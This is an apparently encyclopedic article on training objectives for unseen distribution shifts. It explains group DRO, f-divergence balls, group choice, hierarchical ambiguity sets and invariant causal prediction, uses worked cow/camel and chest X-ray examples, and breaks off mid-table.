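# Training objectives for distribution shifts absent from the training data

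## What makes a distribution shift unseen

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Ordinary training assumes no such difference. When there is one, accuracy often drops, and researchers have proposed training objectives to limit the drop. Some of these objectives minimise the loss on the part of the training data where the model does worst, instead of the average loss. Others favour a predictor that works consistently across several sources of data. How much either kind can help depends on what changed and on whether the training data contained some trace of the change.

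*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Suppose a neural network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures that mostly show cows on green pasture and camels in desert. It reaches a low error by classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, and then fails to recognise a cow in an easy picture taken on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the same mistake in a commercial labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another such picture the closest label was "mammal".

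### Why ordinary training learns the background

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n labelled examples and a loss function ℓ that scores each prediction, ERM picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This average stands in for the risk, which is the expected loss of f on a whole distribution. An environment (many authors say domain) is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country, a hospital or a camera, with its own distribution of inputs X and labels Y. A predictor therefore has a separate risk in every environment e:

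$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$$

A group is a subset of the data treated as a unit, often one combination of label and attribute. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A spurious feature, such as the background here, predicts the label in the training data through a relation that need not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. We have to base that expectation on knowledge about cows, because nothing in the pixels shows that the background is spurious.

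They imagine two environments, in which 80% and 90% of the cows stand on pasture. To turn this into a worked example, we also assume that the two environments are the same size, that cows and camels are equally common, and that camels stand on sand at the same rates as cows stand on pasture. The animal's shape, often blurred or half hidden, identifies it correctly 75% of the time on any background.

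| Where the rule is applied | Accuracy of the background rule | Accuracy of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 (80% of cows on grass) | 80% | 75% |
| Environment 2 (90% of cows on grass) | 90% | 75% |
| Both environments pooled | 85% | 75% |
| Cows on sand only | 0% | 75% |
| New environment (10% of cows on grass) | 10% | 75% |

A classifier can use both features, but when they disagree, the background predicts the label correctly more often. The most accurate rule on the pooled data therefore follows the background alone, and ERM works as intended when it learns that rule.

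Biases like this often come from the way people collect data. Photographers prefer well-lit, centred subjects in the usual places. Crowd workers who write sentence pairs for a language dataset use words like "never" and "nobody" to write contradictions, and those words then predict the label. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) formalise this in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. Each picture has attributes (species, background, lighting, camera), and the distribution factors into p(attributes) · p(picture | attributes). The second factor stays the same everywhere, but the first depends on whoever collects the data, who may unintentionally choose mostly cows on grass. Authors commonly call this selection bias, although Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, reserve that term for biased selection of inputs and treat spurious correlation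 as a separate cause of shift.

Researchers usually shuffle their data before splitting them into training and test sets, which makes the problem harder to notice. Arjovsky and colleagues point to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. Shuffling the cow pictures in the same way would leave 85% of the cows on grass in both sets. It would also remove the difference between 80% and 90%, which was the only evidence that the link between cows and grass can change.

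### The worst-environment goal

What one would like is a predictor whose risk stays low wherever it goes. Arjovsky and colleagues ask for the predictor f whose highest risk in any environment is as low as possible:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every possible environment, observed or hypothetical, including one in which someone switches off the Sun. Judged over this whole set, the shape rule easily beats the background rule, although it is less accurate in both observed environments.

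Nobody can compute this maximum, because training estimates an environment's risk by averaging the loss over examples from it, and an unseen environment has supplied no examples. Training can compute the maximum over the observed environments, $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$, but that does not help in the worked example because the background rule's worst observed accuracy is 80%, still better than 75%.

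So some assumption has to connect the observed environments to the rest. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that without data from the test domain, a method must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ also needs limits. If it included a country where people call cows camels, every predictor that does well in the observed environments would fail there, and guessing would give the best worst-case performance. Arjovsky and colleagues' formal example allows arbitrary changes to the inputs but keeps fixed the way the label arises from its cause, apart from a bounded amount of noise.

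### Three cases of "unseen"

The word "unseen" covers at least three situations, and they call for different assumptions.

- (a) New proportions of groups that all appeared in training. In the pooled training data 15 of every 100 cows stand on sand, and in use 90 of every 100 do.
- (b) A new strength or sign of a correlation that varied across the training environments. The share of cows on grass was 80% in one country and 90% in another, and in a third it is 10%, so that grass now points to camels.
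- (c) A change in something that stayed constant in training. Every training picture shows daylight and the new camera works at night, or a whole group is missing because no cow in the training data ever stood on sand.

Cases (a) and (b) can describe the same photographs but differ in the information available in training. If someone has labelled the backgrounds, the training data split into four groups, and a suitable reweighting of the groups reproduces the new country exactly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the largest loss on any group, guards against every such reweighting. If the only label is the country, reweighting the two countries gives a share of cows on grass between 80% and 90%, so it cannot reach 10%. A method then has to extrapolate from the difference in that share between the two countries, which is the idea behind invariant risk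 minimisation (IRM).

Case (a) also assumes that each group looks the same in use as it did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that this assumption often fails for small groups, because a few examples may represent their group badly. If the few training images of cows on sand all come from one beach at noon, a cow on a beach at dusk is new in the sense of case (c), even though "cows on sand" was a listed group. Existing robust methods did badly when Jo and colleagues changed only how standard benchmarks divide minority groups between training and test.

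Case (c) is a matter of degree. Wiles and colleagues test on a new value of an attribute only if the training data contains at least two others. A model trained on cows on grass and on sand has had some opportunity to learn to ignore the ground, unlike a model trained only on cows on grass, and might therefore handle cows on snow.

A correlation that changes sign can also belong to case (c) rather than case (b). Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe an American online retailer that built a model to predict which new customers would stop buying. In the training period, customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave. Then the company ran its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and among the customers it served afterwards, those who received large discounts by email were more likely to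 stay. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random customer who leaves above a random one who stays) fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network, and by a similar amount for a second type of model. The reversal belongs to case (c) because the training data came from a single nine-month period before the promotion, so there was no second environment for comparison and no way to tell this feature from a stable one.

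Other taxonomies draw the lines a little differently. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish diversity shift, where features appear in only one of the two datasets, from correlation shift, where features appear in both but their relation to the label changes. Write p for training probabilities, q for test probabilities and z for a feature that does not cause the label. For discrete features their measures are

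$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)=0} |p(z)-q(z)|$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z:\,p(z)q(z)\neq 0} \sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y|z)-q(y|z)|$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift both run from 0 to 1. Going from the pooled cow pictures to the country with 10% of cows on grass gives a correlation shift of 0.75 and a diversity shift of 0. Moving all the animals onto snow gives a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, still uses this distinction. But the two measures compare training data with test data and ignore differences among the training environments. If both training countries had exactly 85% of their cows on grass, the correlation shift would still be 0.75, but no algorithm could have learned from the data that the link between cows and grass was unstable. Whether the training data reveal this instability matters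 more for judging a training objective than the size of the shift, so cases (b) and (c) need separate names.

### New cameras and new hospitals

In practice, the cases occur together. Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. A new trap may photograph more coyotes and fewer bobcats than the training traps did (case a). The link between a species and a type of vegetation varies from site to site (case b). The new trap may also have an infrared flash that none of the training traps had (case c).

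Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera-trap locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from those locations and 41% on pictures from locations absent from training. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets, so they doubt that a change in species proportions explains the gap. Backgrounds, lighting and equipment could explain it, but the experiment does not separate their effects. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) deliberately combined shifts and tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, though when one shift was much harder than the others, it tended to determine the overall difficulty.

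Hospitals differ in even more ways. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists disease rates, referral patterns, scanners, laboratory tests and record systems, and treats the resulting loss of performance as expected. The size of the loss is hard to predict. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance at outside sites in all six studies it covered. One classifier lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while another's specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients.

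Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, show how a hospital can become a spurious feature. In their chest X-rays, the pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. A neural network could tell from the image alone which hospital an X-ray came from, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data from those two hospitals. A network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

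To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and varied only how much pneumonia each sample contained. With equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training hospitals. With a tenfold difference, its score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The bias was possible because the training data came from two hospitals. If all the images had come from one, learning to recognize where an image was taken would not have helped the network predict pneumonia.

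### Generalisation and adaptation

This section concerns domain generalisation, which means training on several environments to perform well on another from which no data are available. Domain adaptation is easier because the training procedure also receives unlabelled inputs from the test environment. For the cow classifier, these would be beach pictures. They could show that sand is now common or that the light is different, but not, by themselves, whether sand is now associated with cows.

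Duan and colleagues list reasons why even that much is often missing. Privacy rules keep hospitals from sharing records, a new kind of cyberattack has no earlier samples, and a company entering a new market has no customers there yet. Many deployments fall between the two settings. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call case (a) "subpopulation shift". They use "domain generalisation" when the test domains are entirely new and "hybrid" for mixtures of the two.

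### Who bears the errors

Average accuracy is a poor guide to harm under any of these shifts, because a model may fail only a few people or cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary ERM models on three datasets and scored each group separately. One dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs that they pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Another, CelebA, is an existing set of celebrity portraits, which they grouped by hair colour and gender.

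| Dataset | Average test accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models classified at least 99.9% of even the worst group correctly on the training data, so the training scores did not reveal the problem. Average accuracy can also hide it. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits in CelebA, so a model that got every one of them wrong could still be right more than 99% of the time. The problem persists in recent work. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 57.3% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds under ordinary training. It also occurs outside staged photographs. Koh and colleagues report that a model for classifying land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

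Whether a developer can catch such failures in advance depends on the case. In case (a), the vulnerable group is in the data, so scoring it separately exposes the problem if someone has labelled it. In case (b), a developer might hold out one whole environment as a test, but in the cow example the background rule would still score 80% or 90% and pass. In case (c), the group is also absent from the held-out data, so neither average nor worst-group accuracy can reveal the failure.

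## Minimising the loss of the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes the worst-environment goal computable by narrowing it. The developer chooses a limited set of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the predictor whose highest risk on any of them is as low as possible:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary risk minimisation. A larger set protects against more shifts but usually lowers average accuracy. How the set is built also matters, and in the cow example, two common ways of building it lead to opposite choices of rule.

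### A ball around the training data

One option is to include every distribution close enough to the training distribution p. A common measure of closeness is an f-divergence, which gives the set of all q with

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right]\le\delta$$

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and δ is the radius of the ball. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The ratio q/p weights each training example, so we can picture an adversary who shifts weight towards the examples with the highest losses, as far as δ allows. This requires no group labels. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) develops an objective of this kind to improve performance on "hard" inputs.

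*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved that the idea has a serious flaw for classification. When every mistake counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as 0, the adversary can only move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and how far this raises the error depends only on how many mistakes there were to begin with. The classifier with the lower ordinary error therefore also has the lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100%.

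If the adversary can at most double the weight of any cow or camel picture, the background rule, which is wrong on 15% of the pooled training data, has a worst-case error of 30%. The shape rule's error rises from 25% to 50%. The background rule still has the lower worst-case error because the adversary can add weight to pictures of blurred and half-hidden animals as easily as to pictures of cows on sand.

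In practice, classifiers are trained on smoother losses than this. Hu and colleagues showed that, for two-class problems with such losses, training against the ball amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which reacts more strongly to outliers. This may help in regression, where the same loss is often used for training and testing, but it does not generally make a classifier robust.

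### All mixtures of known groups

The remedy in the same paper is to give the adversary less freedom. The adversary may change how common each group is but not what the examples inside a group look like. Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa and colleagues use, puts no limit on the change in proportions. If the training data consist of m groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them:

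$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1\Big\}$$

This set has infinitely many members, but the worst one is easy to find. Write $R_g(f)$ for the risk on group g. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_{g=1}^m q_g R_g(f)\;\le\;\max_g R_g(f)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the group with the highest risk. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (any of the tied groups if there is a tie), and the objective reduces to minimising the largest of the m group risks.

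The table compares the two rules from the cow example under three uncertainty sets.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case error, background rule | Worst-case error, shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any reweighting that at most doubles each picture's weight | 30% | 50% |
| All mixtures of the two countries | 20% | 25% |
| All mixtures of the four animal–background groups | 100% | 25% |

Only the last set favours the shape rule. In that set, cows on sand form their own group, and the background rule gets all of them wrong. Blur is spread evenly over the four groups, so changing the groups' proportions cannot make blurred animals more common.

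A developer who expects only moderate changes can limit the proportions as well. For one choice of divergence (Pearson's) and a small radius δ, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case risk is

$$R(f)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,\big(R_g(f)-R(f)\big)^2}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group g in training and R(f) is the ordinary risk. The second term is the standard deviation of the risk across groups, so it penalises a model for treating groups unequally. In the cow example the shape rule has no such penalty. It wins as soon as the set includes a mixture in which more than 25% of the animals stand on the unusual background.

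The restriction lowered worst-case error in their experiments. On the "adult" dataset, error under the worst change in class proportions within a fixed budget was 30.4% for both ordinary training (ERM) and training against the ball, but 19.1% for training against changed proportions. The last method had a higher ordinary error, at 18.7% compared with 15.3% for ERM.

### What the guarantee covers

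If the deployment data are a mixture of the training groups, the deployment risk cannot exceed the risk on the worst group. This is the only guarantee, and it covers only case (a). *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) likewise describes the guarantee as covering the convex hull of the source distributions, meaning the set of all their mixtures. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) defines a "group shift" as a change in group proportions with no change inside any group.

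*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they received. Doctors may order some combinations more or less often as clinical practice changes. Group DRO prepares a model for any such change, provided that the patients who receive a given combination remain similar to those in the training data.

The guarantee does not cover case (b), because no mixture of the two training countries resembles the third. Labelling the backgrounds would avoid this by turning the problem into case (a). The guarantee does not cover case (c) either, because no combination of daylight pictures contains a night scene.

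Even within case (a), the worst group may be the wrong one to focus on. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to estimate a number under squared loss. In group 1 the number is always 0.1, and in group 2 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The estimate must be either 0.3 or 0.6.

| Estimate | Risk in group 1 | Risk in group 2 | Worst risk |
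|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

DRO gives an estimate of 0.6, which lowers the loss in group 2 by 0.03 but raises it in group 1 by 0.21. Most of the loss in group 2 is noise that no estimate could remove, but DRO still minimises only that group's loss. In the cow example, a group with unusually blurry photographs could dominate training in the same way.

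Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead, where a group's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk any available predictor achieves on that group. This objective selects 0.3. But they also construct a case where it does worse, selecting a predictor with risks of 0.5 and 0.9 over one with risks of just over 0.5 and 0.4, because a third predictor is perfect on the first group.

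### The training algorithm

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset at each step would be slow, and jumping to whichever group is currently worst can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjust the weights gradually while the model trains. With $L_g$ for the current loss on group g, θ for the model's parameters and η for the step size of the weights, one round looks like this:

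1. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$.
2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Update the model with a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 and equal weights of 0.5, and the step size is 1. The first step gives 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.66. Dividing by their sum, 2.27, gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The next gradient step therefore counts the second group's loss almost three times as much as the first's. If the losses did not change, another round would give weights of 0.12 and 0.88. When the second group's loss falls to the level of the first's, both weights grow by the same factor, so normalisation leaves them unchanged.

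The published version needs even less computation. It draws one group at random, draws an example from that group, and updates only that group's weight before normalising the weights. Training takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. The group label is not an input to the model, so it isn't needed once the model is in use.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the best achievable one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where T is the number of steps. Their bound on this gap grows with the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

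### When the network fits every example

The experiments used the three datasets whose ordinary-training results appeared earlier. Their groups differ greatly in size.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. They show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.
- In CelebA the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Among the women 24% are blond, but among the men only 2%.
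- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions make up 30% of the pairs without a negation word and 76% of the pairs with one. The smallest of the six groups contains 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence has a negation word and nevertheless follows from the first.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on the image data and a pretrained BERT on the text. Under standard settings, group DRO barely improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. On CelebA, it was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

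This happens because of the near-perfect training scores mentioned earlier. When a network fits even the blond men, the loss is close to zero in every group. The average and the maximum are then both close to zero, so a model that is optimal for one objective is optimal for the other. Such a network can still fail on new blond men at test time, because it can memorise the few in the training data individually while relying on gender for everybody else. Reweighting training losses that are already near zero will not discourage this.

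Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, changes the results. The paper tested two forms. One was a penalty on the size of the network's parameters, set to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the image datasets and three through MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
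|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the image datasets, regularisation makes ERM worse on the smallest groups and group DRO much better. A model that cannot fit every example has to make some mistakes. On CelebA, ERM makes them mostly on blond men, who are less than 1% of the examples and so have little effect on the average loss. Group DRO minimises the maximum group loss, which those mistakes would raise. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified only 40.4% of the worst group correctly even in training, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Average test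 accuracy was slightly lower with group DRO, at 91.8% on CelebA with early stopping, compared with 94.6% for ERM.

The explanation fits Waterbirds less well. Group DRO gained 17 percentage points there under standard settings, although both models fitted the training data perfectly. Evidently, two networks can both fit the training data perfectly and still differ in what they have learned.

The low ERM figures also depend on tuning. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached 79.7% on CelebA and group DRO 86.9%, a much smaller gap than the one between 25.0% and 88.3%.

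### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, though not equally for all groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A training loss of 0.1 on 56 images is therefore worse news than a training loss of 0.1 on 3,498. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that depends on the number of examples $n_g$ in each group:

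$$\min_f\;\max_g\left\{\hat R_g(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss on group g, and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to the loss of the largest, the landbirds on land. The two adjusted losses are therefore equal only when the training loss on the waterbirds is about 0.23 lower. Adding the same terms to ERM would have no effect on training, because their average is a constant.

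The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by about one point. Setting C to 4 favoured the small Waterbirds groups too much and reduced performance on the large ones.

### Would fixed weights do as well?

A simpler approach is to give rare groups a larger, fixed weight throughout training. For convex losses, some fixed weighting yields the group DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

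In their experiments, sampling all groups equally often came close to group DRO on the image datasets (83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA) but did much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%). Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got similar results by discarding examples until every group was the size of the smallest. Averaged over four datasets, this method came within 1.7 points of group DRO and trained seven times faster. MultiNLI was again the exception, at 68.9% against 78.0%. When groups differ in difficulty as well as size, balancing their sizes does not equalise their losses, so weights that respond to the losses have an advantage.

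### Choosing the groups

In the work described so far, the researchers knew which attribute was spurious, so they could choose the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the groups are wrong. Its design is based on a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Men and women had chest drains and ECG wires in different proportions, and the model was using these objects to predict disease.

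In their version, the label is fluid around the lungs and the spurious attribute is a pacemaker. The pacemaker agrees with the label in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data it agrees half the time, so it doesn't help predict the label. An ordinary model performs better on one sex than the other in validation, so grouping by sex seems natural.

The mixture argument explains why grouping by sex fails. In any mixture of the two sexes, the presence of a pacemaker agrees with the label between 80% and 95% of the time, so the shortcut still helps predict the label. Grouping by both label and pacemaker allows a mixture in which the two are unrelated. Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test distribution, using a divergence that is zero for a perfect match. Their results combine group DRO with a method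 that samples the groups equally, and the accuracies are averages over the datasets.

| Groups used in training | Smallest achievable divergence | Accuracy for the worse-off group (for X-rays, the worse-off sex) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% |
| Second attribute (for X-rays, sex) | 0.527 | 69.4% |
| Label and spurious attribute | 0.113 | 77.9% |
| Label, spurious attribute and second attribute | 0.000 | 79.2% |

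Grouping by sex, or by its counterpart in the other datasets, did not help the worse-off sex. It gave worse overall performance than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments across four datasets and four methods. Depending on the groups chosen, group DRO and equal sampling did anything from raising the AUC by over 0.07 to lowering it by 0.08. A gap between two groups is thus poor evidence that those are the groups to train on. The choice should depend on whether reweighting the groups can break the spurious link, which a developer can judge only with some idea of what the link is.

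Groups that mix the wrong examples can remove almost all the benefit of group DRO. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) divided CelebA into two groups. In one, every man had dark hair and half the women were blond; in the other, every woman had dark hair and half the men were blond. Raising the weight of either group weakens the link between gender and hair colour for one sex but strengthens it for the other. With this division, group DRO reached 42.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 40.1% for ERM and 86.1% for group DRO with the usual four groups. Accuracy recovered to 82.9% when they also let the weights vary between examples within each group.

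Milder errors in defining the groups do less damage. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender. Alloula and colleagues found that mislabelling up to 10% of the group annotations had little effect and that splitting the right groups more finely did no harm. It therefore seems safer to include an attribute that might be spuriously correlated with the label than to leave it out.

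The larger obstacle is often getting labels at all. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, retested group DRO and several other methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations, as a medical project might face. They concluded that the need for group labels hinders many of these methods in practice, since labelling by hand is often infeasible and the automatic tool they tried struggled when minority groups were very small. (Methods that infer the groups from a model's errors are a separate topic, taken up later.)

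Small groups also make it hard to choose settings such as C or the stopping time. CelebA's validation set contains only 182 blond men, so changing the predictions for two of them changes the group's accuracy by about one percentage point. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points on average when the validation data had no group labels.

### Shifts inside a group

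Correct groups and plentiful labels still leave the assumption that each group looks the same in use as it did in training. Two recent methods relax it. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) adds uncertainty about each group's own distribution to group DRO. So do Jo and colleagues, with what they call a hierarchical ambiguity set ("ambiguity set" being another name for the uncertainty set):

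$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_g Q_g \;:\; q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\epsilon_g\Big\}$$

The upper level is group DRO, which allows any mixture of the groups. At the lower level, each group's distribution may move a distance of up to $\epsilon_g$ from the one seen in training. This is the Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$, which limits how far each example may move, so the set can include images that are absent from the training data. An f-divergence would be little use here, because around a finite dataset it can only reweight existing examples.

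The method moves each image's representation in the network's second-to-last layer, because moving pixels would mostly produce noise, and keeps the label fixed. Representations in group $g$ can move by at most the radius $\epsilon_g=\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. In Waterbirds, the smallest group therefore gets a radius about eight times that of the largest. In each round, the algorithm moves the representation within this radius in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights and the model as group DRO does.

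To test it, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in each benchmark. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training set and all wore glasses in the test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl, such as mallards, in the training set and seabirds, such as gulls, in the test set. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The Waterbirds figures use corrected labels because the original dataset counts three species of landbird as waterbirds.

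| Test | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, unchanged | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, blond men with glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, unchanged | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, seabirds on land | 91.7% | 93.7% |

The method helps most where group DRO performs worst, and it does not reduce performance on the unchanged data. Both levels seem necessary, since a single Wasserstein ball around all the data, without groups, did significantly worse at every radius tested.

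The protection the lower level gives depends on ε, but how far a group will shift in future cannot be determined from the training data. Jo and colleagues choose ε by ordering each group's images by similarity, holding out one end of the ordering and taking the value that works best for the smallest group on the held-out images. This prepares the model for the kinds of variation already present in the group. The CelebA test that put glasses on blond men went beyond that variation, and worst-group accuracy was 18 points lower than on the unchanged test, even with the larger uncertainty set.

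## Learning predictors that hold across environments

Invariance methods address case (b), which group DRO does not cover. In this case, a correlation varies across the training environments and changes further after deployment. The methods use that variation to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, and they drop the rest. The idea comes from research on finding causes in data.

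### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds on a familiar property of causes. If Y depends on a few direct causes and some noise, it responds to those causes in the same way even when something disturbs other parts of the system, including the causes. The relationship between Y and a variable it affects may not stay the same, because the disturbance may change how that variable depends on Y.

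Their main version is linear. It assumes that some set $S^*$ of input variables satisfies, in every environment e,

$$Y^e=\mu+\sum_{k\in S^*}\gamma_k X_k^e+\varepsilon^e$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the variables in $S^*$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs may otherwise change in any way. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), in the faster of its two variants, looks for $S^*$ in three steps:

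1. Take each subset S of the input variables in turn, including the empty one, and fit a regression of Y on S to the pooled data.
2. Test whether the errors of this regression have the same mean and variance in every environment. If they do not, reject S.
3. Report the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

In a small example of the procedure, X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The variance of X1 is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. In both environments, Y is X1 plus noise of variance 10, and X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the best regression in each environment.

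| Subset | First environment | Second environment | Outcome with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 20 | Error variance 30 | Rejected |
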